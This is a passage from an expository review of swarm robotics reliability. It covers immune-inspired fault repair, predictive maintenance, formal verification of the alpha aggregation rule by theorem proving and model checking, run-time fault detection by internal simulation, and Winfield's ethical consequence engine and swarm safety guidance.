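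Timmis and colleagues compared this algorithm with the original one and with two simpler forms of energy sharing, one with a single donor for each faulty robot and the other with three. They simulated ten robots, drained the batteries of one to five of them after 100 seconds, and ran each case ten times for 1,000 seconds. The table shows roughly when the centre of the swarm came within 5 cm of the beacon.

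| Faulty robots | Original algorithm | One donor | Three donors | Granuloma algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 s | 650 s | 650 s | 650 s |
| 2 | 850 s | 900 s | 800 s | 800 s |
| 3 | not reached | not reached | not reached | 850 s |
| 4 or 5 | not reached | not reached | not reached | 950 to 1,000 s |

A single donor robot gave away so much energy that it could run short itself. With three donors, each gave less energy, but they got in each other's way as they converged on the faulty robots. The granuloma algorithm recruited only as many donors as each repair required, and it kept the swarm moving even when half the robots had failed.

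That is a clear improvement in simulation, but the original algorithm had also done better in simulation than in the laboratory. It coped with two stranded robots in simulation, whereas the real swarm broke down in four runs out of ten. Timmis and colleagues left tests on physical robots for later. They also chose a fault that other robots can repair. Sharing charge cannot fix a broken motor, so a swarm with that fault would have to rely on isolation alone, which they did not test separately. The faulty robot must also detect and signal its own fault, which Winfield had identified as a weakness in 2010. Because every test used ten robots, the results do not show whether an immune response would allow swarms to grow much larger.

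### Maintenance before failure

Other researchers developed the immune approach further. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018) added diagnosis, which means working out what kind of fault a robot has as well as whether it has one. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) then proposed dealing with faults before they become failures. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), O'Keeffe developed this idea by applying predictive maintenance, familiar from industrial machinery, to robot swarms.

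O'Keeffe argues that waiting for wear to cause a failure is inefficient. Under a reactive policy, the swarm shuts down or isolates a robot after it becomes faulty, whereas a predictive policy sends a worn robot for repair while it can still travel. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) reports that early detection had already shown an advantage over the reactive policy in many scenarios.

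The timing of the repair matters. In the 2024 study, O'Keeffe gave each motor and sensor a condition score that starts near 1 and falls at random towards 0. Ten simulated robots collected the most items when they returned to base for repair at a score of about 0.7 to 0.8. Returning sooner interrupted the work too often. When they waited until 0.3 or below, some robots could no longer reach the base and became obstacles.

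Robots cannot read these scores directly, so they infer wear from behaviour. Each robot stores five-second samples of its own speed, turning and power use. A sample gains weight when it resembles the robot's own recent behaviour and loses weight when it resembles that of its neighbours. Behaviour that persists in one robot but is rare in the others eventually crosses a threshold, and the robot counts as faulty. The swarm can also keep a shared library of patterns from earlier faults to detect similar ones faster. To test a sensor, the robots check whether two neighbours can each detect the other. This is close to Winfield's 2010 suggestion that robots should learn what is normal by observing each other.

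Comparing a robot with its neighbours works only if enough of them are healthy. False alarms became rare in swarms of five or more, but increased again when most of a ten-robot swarm was wearing out at once, particularly if the robots used the library. Motor wear was also detected later than ideal, typically at a score between 0.4 and 0.6, but usually early enough for the robot to return to base. On average, the swarms achieved between 70% and 97% of their fault-free performance, and in most cases tested no robot failed away from the base.

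The 2010 model also ignores gradual wear. It gives a robot the same chance of failing in the next minute whether it is new or has run for hours, so in the model replacing old robots would make no difference. If robots do wear out, timely maintenance can prevent failures, which has the same effect as a longer MTBF. In the 2010 model, preventing nine failures out of ten would raise the swarm size at which expected failures exceed the allowance from about 35 robots to about 345.

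Winfield's original swarms could not use this remedy as it stands. O'Keeffe's robots can work out where they are and travel to a base, whereas the radio-linked robots and e-pucks could not tell how far away the beacon was. Adding position sensing and a repair station would make the swarm easier to maintain, but would also give each robot more parts that can fail and make the whole swarm depend on that station.

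## From proving swarm behaviour to verifying autonomous robots

Repair and maintenance deal with robots that break, but the 2005 roadmap also called for assurance about swarms in which every robot works. Testing alone could not provide it. Winfield and colleagues pointed out that because the behaviour of the whole swarm is emergent, a design error at that level can only be an error in the specification. Assurance therefore required an exact written specification.

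### An emergent behaviour in symbols

In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005), Winfield, Sa and colleagues tried to prove swarm behaviour using temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on" and ♦ means "at some moment, now or later". The engineer writes a specification for each robot, combines these into a specification of the swarm, writes down the desired emergent behaviours, and tries to prove that they follow from the swarm's specification. If the proof fails, the engineer changes the robots' rules or expects less of the swarm.

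They applied it to a much simplified alpha rule. The robots move on a grid in four directions, ignore collisions, and react only when they have no neighbours left. A robot that finds itself alone turns back and drives straight until it has a neighbour again, then turns left or right at random. Only one robot moves at a time, but the order can be anything. The first property they wanted to prove was:

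□♦ (for every robot i, connected(i))

The first property requires that, however long the swarm has been running, there will be a moment, now or later, when every robot has at least one neighbour. Robots can therefore lose contact temporarily but not permanently. The second property reverses the operators to ♦□ and requires that, from some moment on, every robot has at least k neighbours.

Neither formula requires the swarm to stay connected. With k set at 2, six robots could split into two groups of three and satisfy both. Winfield and colleagues noted this about the second property but left it unchanged because they were demonstrating a method. A specification can therefore look natural and still permit splitting, the alpha rule's best-known failure.

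They used TeMP, an automatic theorem prover, for the proofs. It accepts only a restricted logic, in which a statement about the future can refer to just one unspecified robot at a time. The specification did not fit this logic because being in range involves two robots. They rewrote it for a fixed number of robots on a finite grid and reported that the prover could then handle such proofs, though slowly.

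### Modelling a swarm without walls

An engineer choosing a value for alpha also wants to know what the swarm will usually look like. Winfield and colleagues built a mathematical model for this in 2008. Earlier swarm models estimated how often robots meet by assuming that they spread evenly over an enclosed arena. The radio-linked swarm operates in open space, so there is no fixed area for this calculation.

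They solved this by doing the geometry from a single robot's position. Robots drive at 0.15 metres per second and check their links every three seconds, so two robots can move at most 0.9 metres relative to each other between checks. With a radio range of two metres, a robot can lose only neighbours already more than 1.1 metres away. If its neighbours are spread evenly around it, each has about a 74% chance of being that far away. Combining this with the chance that a neighbour is moving outward gives the probability of losing a link, and a similar calculation gives the probability of gaining one.

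The model then sorts the robots by what they are doing and how many neighbours they have. For robots driving forward with i neighbours, where i is above alpha but below the maximum, the average number at the next check is:

N_i + g_(i−1) N_(i−1) + l_(i+1) N_(i+1) − (g_i + l_i) N_i

Here N_i is the number of such robots now, g_i is the probability that one of them gains a neighbour, and l_i is the probability that it loses one. Robots with fewer neighbours can join the group by gaining one, and robots with more can join by losing one. Robots leave the group when they gain or lose a neighbour.

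Winfield and colleagues compared the model with 40 simulated robots at three values of alpha, running each case ten times for 10,000 seconds. The estimated probabilities matched the measured ones fairly well. The swarm neither scatters nor collapses because a robot with fewer than about alpha neighbours is more likely to gain one than to lose one, while a robot with more is more likely to lose one. The model underestimated how many robots were turning back at any time. In a 2010 talk, Winfield called the model's performance qualitatively excellent and quantitatively reasonable, and listed its simplifications, such as the assumption that robots gain or lose links one at a time.

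This helps a designer set alpha, but it cannot establish safety. The model predicts averages, and it counts a robot's neighbours without recording which robots they are. Two separate swarms of 20 could therefore look the same in the model as one swarm of 40.

### Checking every possible run

Dixon and Fisher, two of the Liverpool computer scientists behind the 2005 specification, returned to the alpha rule, this time using model checking. In this technique, a program explores every state that a finite model can reach, and either confirms that a property holds on every run or produces a run on which the property fails. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied it to two or three robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 squares, with opposite edges joined. Each robot could detect others in the eight squares around it. The researchers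 checked □♦ connected(i) for each robot separately, a property slightly weaker than the 2005 version because the robots need not all be connected at the same moment.

The result depended on how the model represented robots moving at the same time:

| How robots move in the model | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, as long as each keeps getting turns | fails | fails |
| One turn each per round, in any order | fails | fails |
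| One turn each per round, in a fixed order | fails | fails |
| All at once | holds | fails |

Robots that take turns moving can lose contact permanently. If two robots are driving north, one behind the other, at the limit of radio range, and the one in front moves first, it breaks the link. Each robot turns round when its turn comes, so both drive south with the same gap between them and never reconnect. If they had moved together, the link would have held. The 2005 specification allowed moves in any order, so on an unbounded grid it also permits this run, and its first property cannot be proved from the specification.

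Dixon and colleagues concluded that simultaneous movement was the most realistic choice. They argued that real robots drive at nearly the same speed and check their links several times per movement step, so the robots at both ends of a broken link react almost at once. The argument is plausible, but they settled on simultaneous movement after seeing the other choices fail, and robots in the 2008 simulations checked their links only every three seconds, long enough to travel nearly a quarter of their radio range.

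Three robots failed even when they moved together. In one run, two of them head north, one behind the other, while the third heads south and loses contact. It turns round and follows at the same speed, always one square too far behind. The other two never turn back for it, because each still has a neighbour. Doubling the radio range did not solve the problem, nor did requiring two neighbours instead of one. Dixon and colleagues reproduced such runs in a separate simulation and traced them to the alpha rule's known weakness at single links, which the beta rule was designed to fix. Model checking had found a real design flaw in a swarm of three, but it had shown only a two-robot swarm to be correct.

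They also proved that, when robots move together, a failure on a small grid will occur on every larger grid, as long as the failure does not depend on the grid's joined edges. They did not prove the same for successes.

The number of possible states keeps the swarms small. On a grid of n × n squares, a robot can be in any of n² positions, face four ways and be in one of two modes, so r robots have (8n²)^r possible states. On the smallest grid that is 200 for one robot, 40,000 for two and 8 million for three, and some of the three-robot checks took several hours. Ten robots would have about 10²³ states. Faster computers help little because each extra robot multiplies the work by at least 200. Dixon and colleagues hoped to check swarm taxis next, but that needs at least five robots, which would have 320 billion states even without a beacon.

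One way round this is to stop tracking individual robots. Konur, Dixon and Fisher had modelled a food-collecting swarm by counting how many robots were searching, resting and so on. The number of combinations then grows far more slowly, but the model leaves out the robots' positions, on which the alpha rule depends. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio, of Imperial College London, developed methods for verifying swarms of all sizes at once. They extended these methods to calculate the largest proportion of robots that can be faulty while a chosen property still holds. Bjerknes and Winfield had estimated one such limit at 10% from experiments with ten e-pucks. A calculated figure has a firmer basis, but it covers only the kinds of fault included in the model.

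### Detecting faults by simulating a neighbour

A proof about healthy robots no longer applies once one of them develops a fault, so a swarm also needs to detect faults as it runs. The immune-inspired remedy relied on the faulty robot to report itself. Alan Millard, a doctoral student at York whom Winfield co-supervised, worked on a method in which robots check each other. The robots in a swarm are identical, so each can carry a copy of the program that controls its neighbours. It runs that program in an internal simulation, starting from a neighbour's current position, and compares the predicted movement with what the neighbour does. A large difference suggests a fault. Unlike monitoring speed alone, this method can show when a healthy robot would have stopped for a good reason.

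Millard, Timmis and Winfield, in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2014), tested the prediction step on a single e-puck in a round arena 80 cm across. The fault was a left wheel that always turned too slowly, making the robot veer gently left. They chose it because it is harder to spot than a dead motor. They made 15 runs with a healthy robot and 15 with a faulty one, each lasting 20 seconds and starting from the same position, and simulated the healthy robot 100 times. They classed a robot as faulty if it ended up more than a set distance from the average simulated position.

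At first, faulty and fault-free runs looked the same. After seven seconds the method identified every faulty run. At about nine seconds the healthy robot sensed the wall and turned away. Its path then crossed the faulty robot's, and the method briefly missed some faults. False alarms also began to rise, which was more serious because a swarm might then act against a healthy robot. The simulator modelled the infrared sensors crudely, so its predictions became less accurate once the robot had to react to the wall.

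Restarting the simulation regularly from the robot's true position limits the drift. But if it restarts too often, a slight fault has no time to show. Millard and colleagues suggested an interval of about eight seconds for this fault, and expected other faults to need different intervals.

The test was much easier than the task Millard and colleagues had in mind. A camera system tracked the robot, whereas in a swarm its neighbours would have to track it with their own sensors. They also gave the robot a program with no memory, because an observer cannot see what another robot remembers. The radio-linked robots do remember their previous list of neighbours, so an observer would have to guess what was on it. In his thesis, *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) moved from predicting future behaviour to analysing past behaviour, and tested swarms in simulation.

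### Robots that simulate their own actions

At the same time, Winfield was using internal simulation for another purpose. In his "consequence engine", a robot simulates itself and its surroundings to predict the results of each of its possible next actions. In *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, Winfield (2015) set out the computing requirements for a version on e-puck robots. Twice a second, the robot simulates the next ten seconds for each of 30 possible actions. This requires 300 seconds of simulated time every half second, exactly what a simulator running at 600 times real speed can deliver.

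The engine began as a safety device for ruling out actions that would end in a collision or a fall. Winfield (2013), in *Ethical robots*, argued that it was surprisingly easy to extend it so that the robot also considered harm to people. His example has a person walking towards a hole while a robot stands nearby. The engine scores each outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
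|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead and right, accepting a minor collision to prevent a fall. Winfield tried this with real e-pucks and with NAO humanoid robots, using a second robot in place of the person. He did not think such a robot would satisfy a moral philosopher, but he thought it might increase its users' trust.

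Soon afterwards, in 2015, Louise Dennis, Fisher and Winfield published *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, which applied model checking to the way the engine chooses between actions. Dennis's *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023) still credited Fisher and Winfield and worked within a model-checking framework. Verifying one robot's choice of action is more manageable than verifying a swarm, because the model covers only a limited set of actions. It is also narrower, because a proof that the robot picks the least harmful predicted outcome does not help if the prediction is wrong. Millard's false alarms show how quickly a simulation can go wrong near a wall.

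### How much of the link is on record

Winfield connected swarms and ethical robots in a 2015 lecture subtitled "the challenges of verification and validation". The first half covered swarms and the second covered ethical robots. He wrote in the abstract that robots that interact with people must be more than safe if people are to trust them. He also kept several of the same collaborators. Harper, from the 2005 proposal, co-authored work on robot safety with him in 2012. Wenguo Liu, from the 2008 model, worked on the first ethical robot, and Fisher worked on verifying both swarms and ethical robots. Millard's thesis covers the consequence engine and Winfield's ethics experiment in the same chapter as fault detection.

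These sources document methods, people and concerns shared by the swarm work and the later work, but they do not show that the first caused the second. Winfield presented swarms and ethical robots as two cases of the same problem, and the fault detector and the consequence engine developed in parallel.

Winfield's work on transparency is less closely connected to his swarm research. In 2017 he and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a standard that defines measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. Both share the 2005 paper's aim of giving people evidence on which to judge a machine, but neither needs temporal logic, reliability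 models or anything else specific to swarms, so it would be misleading to call them outcomes of the swarm research. A swarm's failures would also be hard to investigate with a black box, since one robot's record might show that it followed its program perfectly even though the swarm split in two.

### Current guidance on assuring swarms

Winfield said in 2010 and again in 2015 that he knew of only one real application of swarm robotics, a group of supply parachutes that steer to land close together. Because engineers have so little experience with real swarms, recent guidance has concentrated on what they should establish before deploying one.

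In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) proposed ten questions for engineers to answer early, while a swarm's design is still easy to change. The questions cover the safety of the public, the environment and the swarm itself. Hunt and Hauert found that researchers had studied fault tolerance, security and human-swarm interaction, but had given little thought to assessing a swarm's safety systematically. They called the checklist preliminary, and engineers who use it still need methods for producing the evidence behind their answers.

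In 2023, researchers including Hauert published AERoS (Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms), a process adapted from existing guidance on assuring machine learning. Swarms resemble machine learning systems in that nobody programs their final behaviour directly. Engineers work through a series of stages, from defining what the swarm must do to checking it in use. At each stage they gather evidence for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The researchers illustrated the process with a swarm of robots running a public cloakroom.

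Formal proof can supply part of that evidence. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argued that testing and simulation alone are not enough to certify autonomous robots, and included the 2008 model of the alpha rule in their survey of formal methods. Engineers can begin to assure a swarm too large for a model checker by combining such a model with test results and an analysis of faults in a safety case.
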